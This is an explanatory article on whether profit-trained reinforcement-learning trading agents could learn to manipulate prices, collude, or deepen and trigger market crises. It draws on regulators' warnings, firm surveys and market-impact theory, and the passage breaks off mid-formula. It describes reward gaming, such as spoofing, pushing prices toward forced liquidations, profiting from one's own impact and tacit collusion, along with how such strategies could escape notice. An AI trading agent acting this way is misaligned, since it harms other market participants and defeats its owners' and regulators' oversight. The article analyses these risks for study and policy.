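# Reinforcement-learning trading agents that exploit market weaknesses and stress events for profit

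## How a trading agent learns, and where a market can be weak

A reinforcement-learning (RL) trading agent is a computer program that learns to buy and sell financial assets by trial and error. Its designer defines a numerical reward, usually profit. During training, the program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Nobody has to tell it how to earn the reward.

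A trading agent can profit in many harmless or useful ways, such as forecasting prices well or collecting a small margin for standing ready to trade. But an agent scored only on profit gets the same credit for pushing a price up before selling, placing orders that mislead other traders, or making money from a stress event, a period of sharp price moves in which buyers or sellers become hard to find. The agent can profit from a stress event that others began, amplify one by adding orders that make the price moves worse, or cause one in a calm market. Whether training can lead to any of these behaviours depends on how the market turns orders into prices and how much of that process the agent encounters during training.

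### The order book and market impact

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, as Gould, Porter and colleagues note in *Limit order books* (2010). A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. It stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available on the other side of the book. The exchange usually fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

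Here is a small book, which Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, use as their example:

| Shares wanted | Bid (price to buy) | Ask (price to sell) | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the bid-ask spread, here 61 cents. The midpoint between the two, about $585.64, serves as the market's current price.

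Suppose somebody now sends a market order to sell 200 shares. The first 18 go at $585.33, the next 18 at $585.32, then 150 at $585.10, 5 at $585.05, and the last 9 at $585.01. The seller gets an average of about $585.14 a share, about 20 cents less than the best bid before the order. The highest bid left in the book is $585.01, so the midpoint has dropped by 16 cents and the spread has widened to 93 cents. The order alone moved the price, without any news about the company, and that movement is its market impact. An order to buy 200 shares would have raised the midpoint by only 2 cents, because this book is much thicker near the top on the selling side.

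Many of the waiting offers in a typical book come from market makers, traders who keep offers to buy and sell in the market and earn the spread between them. Gould and colleagues note that market makers risk holding an unwanted asset while its price moves and dealing with better-informed traders. A market with plenty of waiting offers is liquid. Albert Kyle divided liquidity into tightness (a quick purchase and resale costs little), depth (it takes a large order to move the price) and resiliency (the price recovers quickly from a random shock). The example book is not very tight, and its buying side is shallow.

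Part of an order's impact fades and part may last. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, describe the usual division. Temporary impact comes from using up the waiting offers and disappears as new ones arrive. Permanent impact remains because the trade carried information about what the asset is worth. For large orders, which traders normally execute in pieces, researchers have found a regular pattern, the square-root law:

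I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here I is the price change as a fraction of the price, Q the size of the whole order, V the average daily volume, σ the typical daily price fluctuation, and Y a constant that usually lies between 0.5 and 1. If a stock moves 2% on a typical day and Y is 1, an order for 1% of the average daily volume shifts the price by 0.2%, and an order four times as large shifts it by only 0.4%.

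The evidence for this curve is unusually good for a social science. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the orders of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over almost eight years. The average exponent across 2,299 stock samples was 0.489. An exact square root would give 0.5, and a small known bias in their estimator accounts for the difference. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, reports the same shape for Apple shares in 2024 and 2025. His data are weaker because the American feed does not identify traders, so he had to reconstruct which trades belonged together.

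### Learning to trade by trial and error

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built an agent simple enough to show all the parts of RL. It trades a single simulated asset for 21 steps and must finish with none of it, so each run is a round trip. At every step, the agent observes the state, which consists of its holdings, the step number and the current price. It then takes an action by choosing a quantity to buy or sell, up to 15 units. It receives a reward computed from the price and the quantity, minus a charge that grows with the square of the quantity. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training adjusts that rule.

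The agent maximises the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for slightly less. Tsaknaki and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99 per step, so a reward 20 steps away keeps about 82% of its weight. Pushing a price up before selling costs money at first, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would never do it.

A trading agent also needs to explore. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a greedy agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Early in training those expectations are mostly wrong, and the agent may never try the action that would have corrected them. Designers therefore add randomness. Tsaknaki and colleagues added random noise to each quantity the agent chose and reduced the noise as training went on. In the first practice runs, the agent bought and sold without any pattern. By the five-hundredth, it bought for 20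 steps and sold everything on the last.

The agent did not learn all of that strategy itself. The round-trip rule made the final sale compulsory, and the reward formula determined the direction, since the agent sold first when the researchers reversed the sign of the formula's price term. Nearly every experiment in the field raises the question of how much the agent learned, because the person who writes the reward and the list of possible actions has already decided part of the strategy.

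Two learning methods recur in this literature. The first, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) defines the entry as the expected cumulative reward from taking that action in that state. After each step, the program moves the entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If an entry is 10, the reward is 2, the best next entry is 12 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 12 = 13.88, and the entry rises a little towards it. Over many repetitions, the entries for loss-making purchases come to include the value of the profitable sale they make possible.

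A table doesn't work when actions are continuous quantities, such as "sell 3.7 units". Dividing each quantity into a few levels helps only in small problems, since even a robot arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 2,187 possible actions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which replaces the table with two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of an action in a given state and learns from the same kind of target as Q-learning. The actor takes the state as input and outputs one action, and training adjusts it toward actions that the critic values more highly. The program stores past experience and learns from random samples of it. It computes its targets with slowly changing copies of both networks, because otherwise the estimates tend to diverge. The agent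 of Tsaknaki and colleagues uses DDPG.

### What the training market lets an agent discover

The simplest way to train a trading agent is to play back recorded prices, which *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) describes as common practice. This makes the agent a price-taker, because the recorded prices stay the same whether it buys one share or a million. However long it trains, it cannot learn that its orders move the market, because in its training data they don't. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which presents a set of simulated training markets, argues that this assumption makes RL unnecessary, since the agent's actions leave its environment unchanged. That is slightly too strong, because the agent's own holdings and costs still carry over from one step to the next, but it is true that the recorded market does not respond to the agent.

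An agent may learn things from recorded data that do not work outside it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, warn of simulator shortcuts, such as trading at a price that nobody could have obtained at that moment. Abbade and Costa show how much an agent's behaviour can change when the simulator charges it for moving prices. With a flat fee of 0.1%, one of their agents turned over 19% of its portfolio a day, at a daily cost of about $200,000. When the simulator included price impact, the same algorithm turned over 1% a day at a daily cost of $8,000, and its total return on later data fell only from 22% to 18%.

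Some designers replay every recorded order, not just the prices. The agent's market orders then use up real offers, and the agent gets worse prices as it works through the book. But the orders that arrive afterwards are still the historical ones, whatever the agent does, which *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) acknowledges as a limitation of its own replay system. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the price therefore has to return to its recorded path, so the agent's trades can have only temporary impact.

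Balch and colleagues compared market replay with a reactive simulation, in which prices and other traders respond to the agent. They added large market orders to a replayed morning of trading, each twice the size of the best waiting offer. The price jumped and then drifted back towards the recorded path. For the reactive simulation, they filled an artificial market with 100 simple traders, each with its own noisy estimate of what the asset was worth. They ran every simulation twice from the same random seed, once with a large order and once without. In this market, the price settled at a new level after the large order. The simulated traders who had dealt with the order held different amounts afterwards, so they made different offers.

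Balch and colleagues decline to say which of the two simulations is closer to a real market, and they point out that in a live market nobody can observe what would have happened without the order. Their reactive version agrees better with existing models of impact. Its weakness is that an agent can learn to fool the simulated traders by exploiting behavior that a researcher built into them.

A halfway option is also common. In the market used by Tsaknaki and colleagues, a formula moves the price after each trade. An agent there can learn to profit from its own impact on the price, but it can't learn to mislead other traders because there are none. In a live market it could in principle learn both, though it would be experimenting with real money.

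Price-takers can still do harm. Recorded data contain real crashes, so an agent can learn to profit from stress by selling early in a fall. Once its owner deploys it with enough capital, the same selling will amplify the fall, even though nothing in training rewarded that. Some firms are large enough for this to happen. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (2021), a survey, puts the leading firms' share at over 10% of total trading volume. However, an agent can't learn from recorded prices to cause a crisis for profit.

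### Where a market can be weak

An agent exploits a market when it profits from a weakness in how the market works. The experiments and court cases on this subject involve five kinds of weakness.

- Impact may depend unevenly on order size. Suppose that every single trade shifts the price for good by the square root of its size. Twenty purchases of one unit then lift the price by 20 notches, while one sale of 20 units lowers it by about 4.5. A trader could buy slowly, sell at once and leave the price higher than before, and if trading costs are small enough the round trip pays. Tsaknaki and colleagues assume a curve of this type, with an even flatter exponent of 0.1. The Tokyo evidence does not establish it, though. Sato and Kanazawa count consecutive purchases by one trader as a single large order, and by that measure the twenty purchases and the one sale have the same impact.

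- Other traders react to the visible book. The example book shows 950 shares for sale and 491 wanted, which a program might read as a sign that the price will fall. Programs do read such things: Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cites a Dutch survey in which trading firms' models relied on the size and balance of the book, recent trends and volatility. Anyone can alter that balance by posting limit orders and cancelling them before they trade. Doing so with orders one means to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand, is spoofing.

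- Some contracts settle on a traded price. Imagine a contract that pays its holder for any fall in the midpoint of the example book, on 100,000 shares. The sale of 200 shares described earlier costs the seller about $100 compared with the midpoint before the sale. If settlement happens just afterwards, the 16-cent fall brings in $16,000. The weakness is the mismatch between a thin market that sets the price and a much larger position that depends on it.

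- Institutions split large orders in ways that others can predict. About a third of institutional trades by value took more than a week to complete in the data behind *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008). One result is that a purchase tends to be followed by more purchases, and *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory* (2023) presents quantitative evidence that order-splitting is the reason. An agent that recognises the first pieces can buy ahead of the rest.

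- Some holders have to sell whatever the price. Hall mentions risk limits and stop-loss rules, which require a trader to close a position once losses reach a set level. Borrowed money has the same effect in cryptocurrency futures, where, as Zhu and Cai describe, the venue liquidates a position whose collateral has run short. If a push takes the price down to such a threshold, the forced sales carry it further, and whoever sold beforehand can buy back more cheaply.

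### Ordinary trading, harmful trading and manipulation

Exploiting a market weakness is not in itself an offence. Most trading profits come at somebody's expense, and some of the trades that earn them also make prices more accurate. Exploiting a weakness can be ordinary profitable trading, legal trading that leaves the market worse off, or manipulation. In the European Union, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, *Market manipulation*, defines manipulation to include trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The Dutch regulator's summary, AFM's *Market manipulation*, also lists securing a price at an abnormal or artificial level and feeding false information into a benchmark. Placing an order can be manipulation even if the order never trades, according to the Austrian regulator's guidance, FMA's *Market manipulation*.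 Many laws also require intent, which is hard to identify in a program.

Hall describes a case that is hard to classify as ordinary or harmful trading. A trader sees that an asset is already underpriced but correctly predicts that other holders will have to sell much more of it, so the trader sells too. The trader deceives no one, and acting on a good forecast is what traders normally do. But the sale pushes the price further below what the asset is worth, and in a crisis it deepens the fall. Arguably, early selling also warns everyone else sooner. Whether the warning is worth the damage probably depends on how many other holders are forced to sell, and the trader's own order record would not be enough to decide the question.

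Cancelled orders can be part of manipulation or of trading that is harmful but lawful, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Cancelling is routine. In a single hour of data, Balch and colleagues counted 41,554 new limit orders and 38,791 full or partial cancellations. A market maker that withdraws its bids whenever selling picks up leaves sellers with fewer buyers just when they need them, which is harmful but generally lawful. An agent is manipulating the market if it posts large bids that were never real offers, sells to traders who are reassured by them, and withdraws the bids whenever a seller comes close. The bids and cancellations could look much the same in both cases, even though the market maker's bids were real offers until conditions changed. Investigators can look for messages or testimony about a human trader's purpose, but with a learned policy they have only its behaviour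 and the reward used to train it.

That reward connects trading agents to a wider problem in machine learning, reward misspecification, in which a reward leaves out something its designer wanted. Hall mentions a program trained to maximise its score in a computer game, which might loop endlessly to collect bonus points when its designer wanted it to play the game well. He sees the same gap in markets, where each trader pursues returns but the public needs a stable and efficient market. This is why he warns that a profit-seeking agent might learn to amplify shocks. Tsaknaki and colleagues also make the connection, noting that an agent rewarded for trading profit may manipulate prices although nobody asked it to. The term fits best when a firm wanted lawful profit but specified only profit. It also fits the simulator shortcuts, which harm the agent's owner. It fits less well when a firm is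 content with profit from any source that regulators will not punish. Such a firm has specified its reward correctly, so describing its wishes more carefully would not prevent the harm to other people.

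## What regulators have warned of, and what firms report

Hall's warning that a profit-seeking agent might learn to amplify shocks comes from what he called an extended thought experiment, in a speech he gave in May 2024. He was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, but he was speaking for himself. He asked whether neural networks could one day choose and carry out trading strategies on their own, and how that would affect market stability. He said the risks lay in possible future systems, and that he saw nothing of the kind in the market at the time.

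### Hall's two agents

Hall imagined two trading agents. The first trades on value: it estimates what an asset is worth from all the available information, then buys when the price is below that estimate and sells when it is above. It could make prices more accurate, and because investors move their money to whoever earns the most, it might soon replace human traders. Hall worried that it would also be brittle. He cited an image-recognition network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. A tiny change in prices might likewise flip a trading agent from buying to heavy selling, and if many firms ran similar agents with borrowed money, they could all sell at once. This reminded Hall of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost collapsed after the Russian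 crisis of 1998. A value agent that deepens a crisis this way also loses money, so it has failed at its own task.

The other agent analyses order flow and predicts what other traders are about to buy or sell, including forced sales. Fast trading programs already do some of this, for instance by sending small orders to see how others respond.

A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts the value agent, but the flow agent can profit from it, and Hall expected it to learn this in training. He then asked why an agent that benefits from such shifts would not try to make them more likely or larger. At the extreme, it might learn that an unstable market offers the biggest profits, and so amplify any outside shock. Its owner might not notice anything beforehand, because there would be no shock to amplify on a normal day.

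The weakest step in the argument is from profiting from market stress to causing it, since an agent may be able to do the first without being able to do the second. Hall raised this step as a question and did not describe an agent that had taken it. He also said that human traders already have the same incentive in principle, and that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with it through the rules on market abuse. A training process that finds the strategy without anyone having intended it would be new.

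Two pieces of evidence in Hall's speech come close to showing that trading agents can learn to profit by worsening a crisis. In a simulation study, agents rewarded for profit learned, in some settings, to earn almost as much as a cartel would, although nobody had told them to collude. This makes it more plausible that profit alone can lead an agent to a harmful strategy, but these agents did not learn to worsen a crisis. Hall also pointed to real flash crashes, in which automated trading by high-frequency firms created self-reinforcing waves of selling. He did not claim that the programs had learned that amplifying a sell-off was profitable, but he proposed stress tests to check whether future agents have learned this.

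### The committee's version

In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee warned in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that if firms gave advanced trading models more autonomy, the models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in a way that triggers or amplifies price movements. It gave the example of a model that learns that stress events increase its opportunities for profit, and then acts to make such events more likely.

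Hall had mostly described an agent that makes an existing shock worse. The committee's example is an agent that helps cause one, which is a stronger claim, but the committee argued for it less and cited no experiment or observed case. It did explain why a firm might be slow to notice. Some models can learn in markets where other models are also learning, and their outputs are hard to explain, so collusion or manipulation might emerge without the manager intending it or knowing about it.

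The committee did not predict that AI would make markets less stable overall. Better risk models could leave firms less exposed when prices fall, so fewer would have to sell in a hurry. The committee also cited the view of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that more customised investment products could make investors' holdings less alike. It cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that herding and market concentration were the industry's top concerns about generative AI in capital markets. Herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, can happen even if no agent has learned that stress is profitable.

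### Later warnings and the pressure from Parliament

Most official statements since then have been about herding. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had raised both dangers in 2024, asking whether trading models might lead to sophisticated manipulation or to crowded trades that make a crisis more volatile, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

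In January 2026 the MPs accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports, and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the charge that April in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank was testing AI risks, as Reuters' report on her letter, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), says in its headline, but it was running two very different kinds of test.

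One is scenario analysis, which covers what AI investment and adoption could do to the economy and to asset prices, for example if the shares of AI companies fell sharply. It has little to do with how a trading agent behaves. The other is simulation. Breeden wrote that the Bank and its foreign counterparts were studying when AI agents in financial markets might herd and so amplify stress. The work could also explore how an agent's objective function, the formula it maximises, should take account of public policy. For an RL agent, that would mean changing the reward.

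The Bank runs its simulation work, Project Logos, with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated market in which large language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The aims it lists include examining amplification under stress and trying out ways to shape the agents' behaviour. The agents are general-purpose language models, and the plan does not include training them on trading profit. Logos may well show whether such models tend to buy and sell the same things, but it does not test whether training on profit leads an agent to crises, so a reassuring result would leave Hall's question open.

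Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech she gave in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026. She said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility during market stress, especially if their objectives drift away from the original goals or from public policy. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank was considering whether markets need an automatic stop if faulty models cause a meltdown. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) calls the speech her first signal that agents may need their own rules. Drifting objectives are a different fault from the one Hall described, in which a flow agent pursues its original objective too well.

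November 2026 brought several more warnings:

- Hall, about to leave the committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports. He treated the problem as an old one, the agent who does not do what the principal wants, and did not ask for new regulations, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).
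- Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. This is the nearest American counterpart to the British warnings. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* adds that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk. They were pointing to cyberattacks, complex financing and a possible fall in AI shares, so the figure says little about trading agents.
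- The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) refers to recent incidents that illustrate how difficult it is to align and control AI agents, alone or in groups. Its summary draws the lesson for cyber and operational risk and does not mention trading.
- In the same assessment, the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) also notes its concern that many agents together could strain markets even if each one works as intended.

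The warnings have become more frequent and more urgent since 2024, but the public evidence behind this particular fear has barely changed. The warnings are also not independent of each other, because Hall sat on the committee that published the 2025 report, and the report cites his speech. Hall's judgement is still useful because, as a former trader, he knows which positions gain in a crisis and which holders have to sell, and he can describe a plausible mechanism that a computer scientist might miss. But no expert can tell from experience how often training would produce agents that use that mechanism, because hardly anyone has run such agents at scale and published the results.

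### How far firms use such agents

Much of the machine learning used in trading could not do what Hall fears, because it only makes predictions. Shortly before his speech, the Dutch markets authority (AFM) surveyed firms that trade with their own money. According to Hall's summary, machine learning was widespread among them, but most of it was supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome. The firms usually used linear and logistic regression, which are old and simple methods. Such a program may predict that a price will fall, but a separate rule, normally written by a person, determines how to respond. Most of the firms thought RL might be promising in the future.

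The Bank of England found something similar a year later, when its staff talked to high-speed trading firms and hedge funds. These firms used decision trees and some neural networks to predict prices, generally inside rule-based systems with a person involved. They were also experimenting with strategies that could run with little human involvement. Learning such a strategy is much harder than learning to predict prices and takes far more data, because the model must also determine when and how much to trade, adapt to other traders and stay within the firm's risk limits. Data are scarcest for unusual conditions, in which a neural network may behave unexpectedly, so firms have a commercial reason to be cautious regardless of what regulators think.

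RL is already in live use for a narrower job, carrying out large orders for clients. JPMorgan (with LOXM, from 2017) and Royal Bank of Canada (with Aiden, from 2020) have both described such programs. A program of this type has a set amount to buy or sell, and its reward depends on getting a good average price. This reward favors keeping market impact small, and the program normally has no position of its own that would gain from a crisis.

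Larger surveys measure autonomy in different ways. The Bank and the FCA have surveyed British financial firms about every two years, most recently in 2026. CIO Dive reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and FCA, 2024 | AI uses with some autonomous decision-making | 55% |
| Bank and FCA, 2024 | AI uses that are fully autonomous | 2% |
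| Bank and FCA, 2026 | firms whose agents can act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Bank and FCA, 2026 | firms with agents that have conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Bank and FCA, 2026 | firms with agents that have broad autonomy | 2% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | agent-using financial firms that give agents autonomy | 93% |

The two figures of 2% do not show whether anything changed over the two years, because one is a share of AI uses and the other a share of firms. The gap between 2% and 93% probably reflects differences in wording more than in behaviour, since an agent that acts within tight restrictions could count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other.

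The British figures also come from small samples. According to Legal 500, 196 firms responded in 2026, but the detailed findings generally rest on 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the survey was voluntary. Firms that trade with their own money, which matter most here, may be largely missing. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which covers 118 firms, lists asset managers, stockbrokers and wholesale brokers in its investment and capital markets group, but not firms that trade with their own money. The Financial Policy Committee said in 2025 that it wanted more responses from underrepresented sectors.

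These categories don't separate trading from other work, or RL from other methods. An agent that answers customers' emails and one that sells government bonds could both have "conditional autonomy". The figures support the Bank's view that few firms let agents run freely, but they don't measure those firms' share of any market. That share matters because a single large trading firm can affect a market more than a hundred small brokers.

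Even less is known about agents that trade for private investors. Officials have mostly discussed who is responsible for them. Barr said that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorized an agent acting in their account, and Business Quarter reports that some institutions restrict automated access by third parties. The British survey covers agents that firms deploy, not those that their customers bring. A single retail account is usually too small to move a large market, but many accounts running the same agent could all buy or sell at the same time.

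### What secrecy hides

An outsider can't judge whether a firm's agent could learn to profit from a crisis that it deepens without knowing the agent's reward, the actions open to it, the market it trained in and the firm's positions in other markets. An exchange's records show the agent's orders but none of this information. The Bank found that trading firms mostly build their models in-house. Firms have good reason not to describe these models, because a strategy loses value once competitors copy it.

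Firms may never disclose some of the most useful evidence. If developers notice in a simulation that their agent has learned to manipulate prices, they can change the reward and tell nobody. Publishing the discovery would help competitors and might draw the FCA's attention. A survey about adoption would also miss it, because the firm never deployed the agent. According to Legal 500, the FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. That should help with live systems, but probably less with behaviour that a firm catches in testing.

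Secrecy makes the absence of a public case weaker evidence against the warnings than it would be in a field with public accident reports, but it does not make the warnings more likely to be true. A firm may also not know what its own agent has learned. About half of the firms in the 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. That figure partly reflects models bought from outside vendors, and trading firms that build their own should understand them better.

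### Five conditions

An agent can learn to deepen or cause a crisis for profit only if five conditions hold at once. Hall and the committee both rely on these conditions in their arguments, but neither sets them out separately.

1. Stress pays under the agent's reward. It does for an agent that bets on falling prices, or one that buys cheaply from holders who have to sell. It may not for a market maker, who earns wider spreads in a crisis but can lose more on an unwanted holding. If the designer subtracts a charge for risk, stress may also stop being attractive even where it is profitable on average.

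2. The agent's orders can change the chance or the depth of stress. In a large, calm market this is hard, since even an order for 1% of a day's volume normally moves the price only a little. The agent needs a thin market, a great deal of capital, or other holders who are already close to a forced sale. It also has to close its position afterwards, and buying back pushes the price up again.

3. Training lets the agent see this. Recorded prices cannot, so it would have to learn in a live market or in a reactive simulation where crises occur and depend partly on its orders. Hall assumed a training market of this kind when he imagined his flow agent.

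4. The agent can find a plan that loses money first. Suppose it explores by choosing at random between buying and selling. It will then make 20 sales in a row about once in a million attempts. The agent of Tsaknaki and colleagues did learn its long run of purchases, probably because each extra purchase already raised its profit a little. A plan that pays only when the price reaches a level where others have to sell offers no such partial reward. The agent must also give enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent that acts once a second gives a profit five minutes away only about 5% of its full weight.

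5. The limits on its trading leave the plan open. A cap on positions may keep the agent too small to matter, and a loss limit may stop it before the plan starts to pay. But a loss limit does nothing about a plan that is profitable from early on, and neither limit measures the harm to other traders.

To illustrate the first two with hypothetical numbers, suppose an agent earns $1,000 on a calm day and $50,000 on a day of stress. If heavy selling raises the chance of stress from 1% to 5%, the expected gain is 4% of the $49,000 difference, or $1,960. If the agent's reward counts only profit, the selling is worth it when it costs less than that. An agent that can raise the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point expects to gain less than $5, and almost any trading cost would outweigh that.

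A large price-taker trained on recorded crashes can amplify a real fall without meeting the third condition, and herding can cause harm even when no single agent is large. The warnings from Breeden and the Financial Policy Committee about agents that act alike could therefore prove right even if no agent ever learns to cause a crisis.

The five conditions are also linked. More capital lets an agent place orders that move prices more and withstand larger losses. A firm that wants to cut its trading costs has good reason to train its agents in a simulator where orders move prices, since Abbade and Costa's agent traded at far lower cost after such training. The same simulator could also teach an agent that it can profit by moving prices.

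## Profiting from one's own effect on prices: the theory and the learning experiments

An agent that trains in a market where its orders move prices may learn to profit from that movement alone. A dynamic arbitrage is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings and has a positive expected profit that comes only from the agent's own market impact. In the most familiar form, the pump and dump, a trader buys until the price has risen and then sells. Fraudsters usually raise the price with false claims about a small company, but in a dynamic arbitrage the purchases alone raise it.

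Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, defined such round trips and called them "price manipulation". Many later papers also use that name, which is confusing because the definition does not involve deceit or intent. A dynamic arbitrage may or may not legally be market manipulation. It is possible only in a market with a particular weakness, and one can work out mathematically whether a given model of market impact has that weakness.

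### Why permanent impact has to be proportional

Huberman and Stanzl give an example with three trades. A share starts at $10, and at first each share bought permanently raises the price by $1. Later the market becomes so deep that trades no longer move the price. A trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, waits until the market is deep, and sells both at $12 for a profit of $1. Buying ten shares each time earns $100, because the profit is the square of the number of shares in each purchase.

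That market is exploitable because its depth changes. Huberman and Stanzl proved that when depth is constant, a dynamic arbitrage exists unless permanent impact is proportional to trade size. Their proof constructs a profitable round trip for each way proportionality can fail. If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, the trader buys many times and then sells the same number of times. If one purchase of 100 shares moves the price more than 100 sales of a single share, the trader buys in hundreds and sells one at a time, and if the purchase moves the price less, the trader buys one at a time and sells in hundreds. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while the costs grow more slowly, so a long enough round trip is profitable.

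Temporary impact can take many more shapes than permanent impact without making price manipulation profitable. If permanent impact is proportional to trade size, manipulation is unprofitable as long as the total price concession on each trade, temporary plus permanent, is at least half of the permanent part.

Huberman and Stanzl argue that a working market cannot let expected profit grow without limit and faster than the risk, because traders would then want to trade infinite amounts. A market could still work if it contained a smaller opportunity, such as one worth a few cents, which matters for the experiments below.

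### Impact that fades

In real markets much of the impact wears off. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the theory to this case. In his model, trading pushes the price by an amount proportional to the trading speed raised to a power δ, and the push then decays as 1/t^γ, where t is the time since the trade.

A low δ means that slow trading moves the price a lot for the amount traded, which favours buying slowly and selling fast. A high γ means that the price move fades quickly, so less of it is left when the trader sells. Gatheral's 2008 talk, *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, shows that slow buying followed by fast selling is profitable unless γ + δ is at least 1. The published estimates he cites are about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for γ, so real markets seem to lie close to this boundary. For an impact curve that rises without limit as trading approaches the fastest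 speed the order book allows, Gatheral derives a separate condition, that γ must be at least about 0.415.

If a trade's effect on the price fades exponentially, only impact proportional to trading speed prevents traders from profiting from their own impact. Gatheral's example uses square-root impact instead. The trader buys at a speed of 0.2 for five-sixths of the time and sells at a speed of 1 for the remaining sixth. The expected cost is −0.0017, a small profit before the bid-ask spread.

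When impact follows a power of the trading speed, keeping γ + δ at 1 or above is necessary to rule out profitable round trips, but not sufficient. Lee (2026), in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, proved that in the same model, with the same 1/t^γ decay, every δ other than 1 allows a profitable round trip if trading has no other costs. With both exponents at 0.5, so that they add up to exactly 1, Lee's strategy sells slowly throughout and buys in 64 short bursts during the last 30% of the time, each at about 52 times the selling speed. Checking only plans with one buying speed and one selling speed would miss this strategy.

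The evidence for a square-root curve is very good, but whether such a curve lets traders profit from their own impact depends largely on where in the process it enters. In Gatheral's model, the curve applies separately to each moment's trading, so a trader gains by choosing how to split an order. Lee proved that no round trip can profit from its own impact if the price instead follows the square root of accumulated trading, with older trades gradually counting for less. The Tokyo evidence concerns whole orders, as does Farmer, Gerig and colleagues' *How efficiency shapes market impact* (2010), which also describes the impact of large split orders as concave, meaning that it grows less than proportionally with order size. That evidence is compatible with Lee's model. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) also looks for a way to have concave permanent impact over a whole order without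 a dynamic arbitrage.

Trading costs narrow the opportunity further. Lee shows that a bid-ask spread alone makes small round trips unprofitable but not sufficiently large ones, because the cost of the spread grows in proportion to the amount traded while the gain grows faster. A charge that grows with the square of the trading speed makes the large ones unprofitable but leaves some small ones profitable. When impact is concave, the two costs together, if high enough, make all round trips unprofitable.

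There is some evidence that the spread prevents such profits in practice. Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, studied sovereign bonds on MOT, an electronic trading platform of the Italian exchange. Trading one bond also moves the prices of others. In theory, trading bond A must move the price of bond B as much as trading B moves the price of A, or a trader could push prices through one bond and profit in the other. Schneider and Lillo found significant violations of this symmetry, but simple strategies could not profit from them after paying the spread.

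### A market built to be exploitable

The market of Tsaknaki and colleagues fails Huberman and Stanzl's test on purpose. When the agent trades a quantity v (positive for a purchase, negative for a sale), two formulas apply:

Permanent change in price = θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ

Price per unit paid or received = previous price + κ × v

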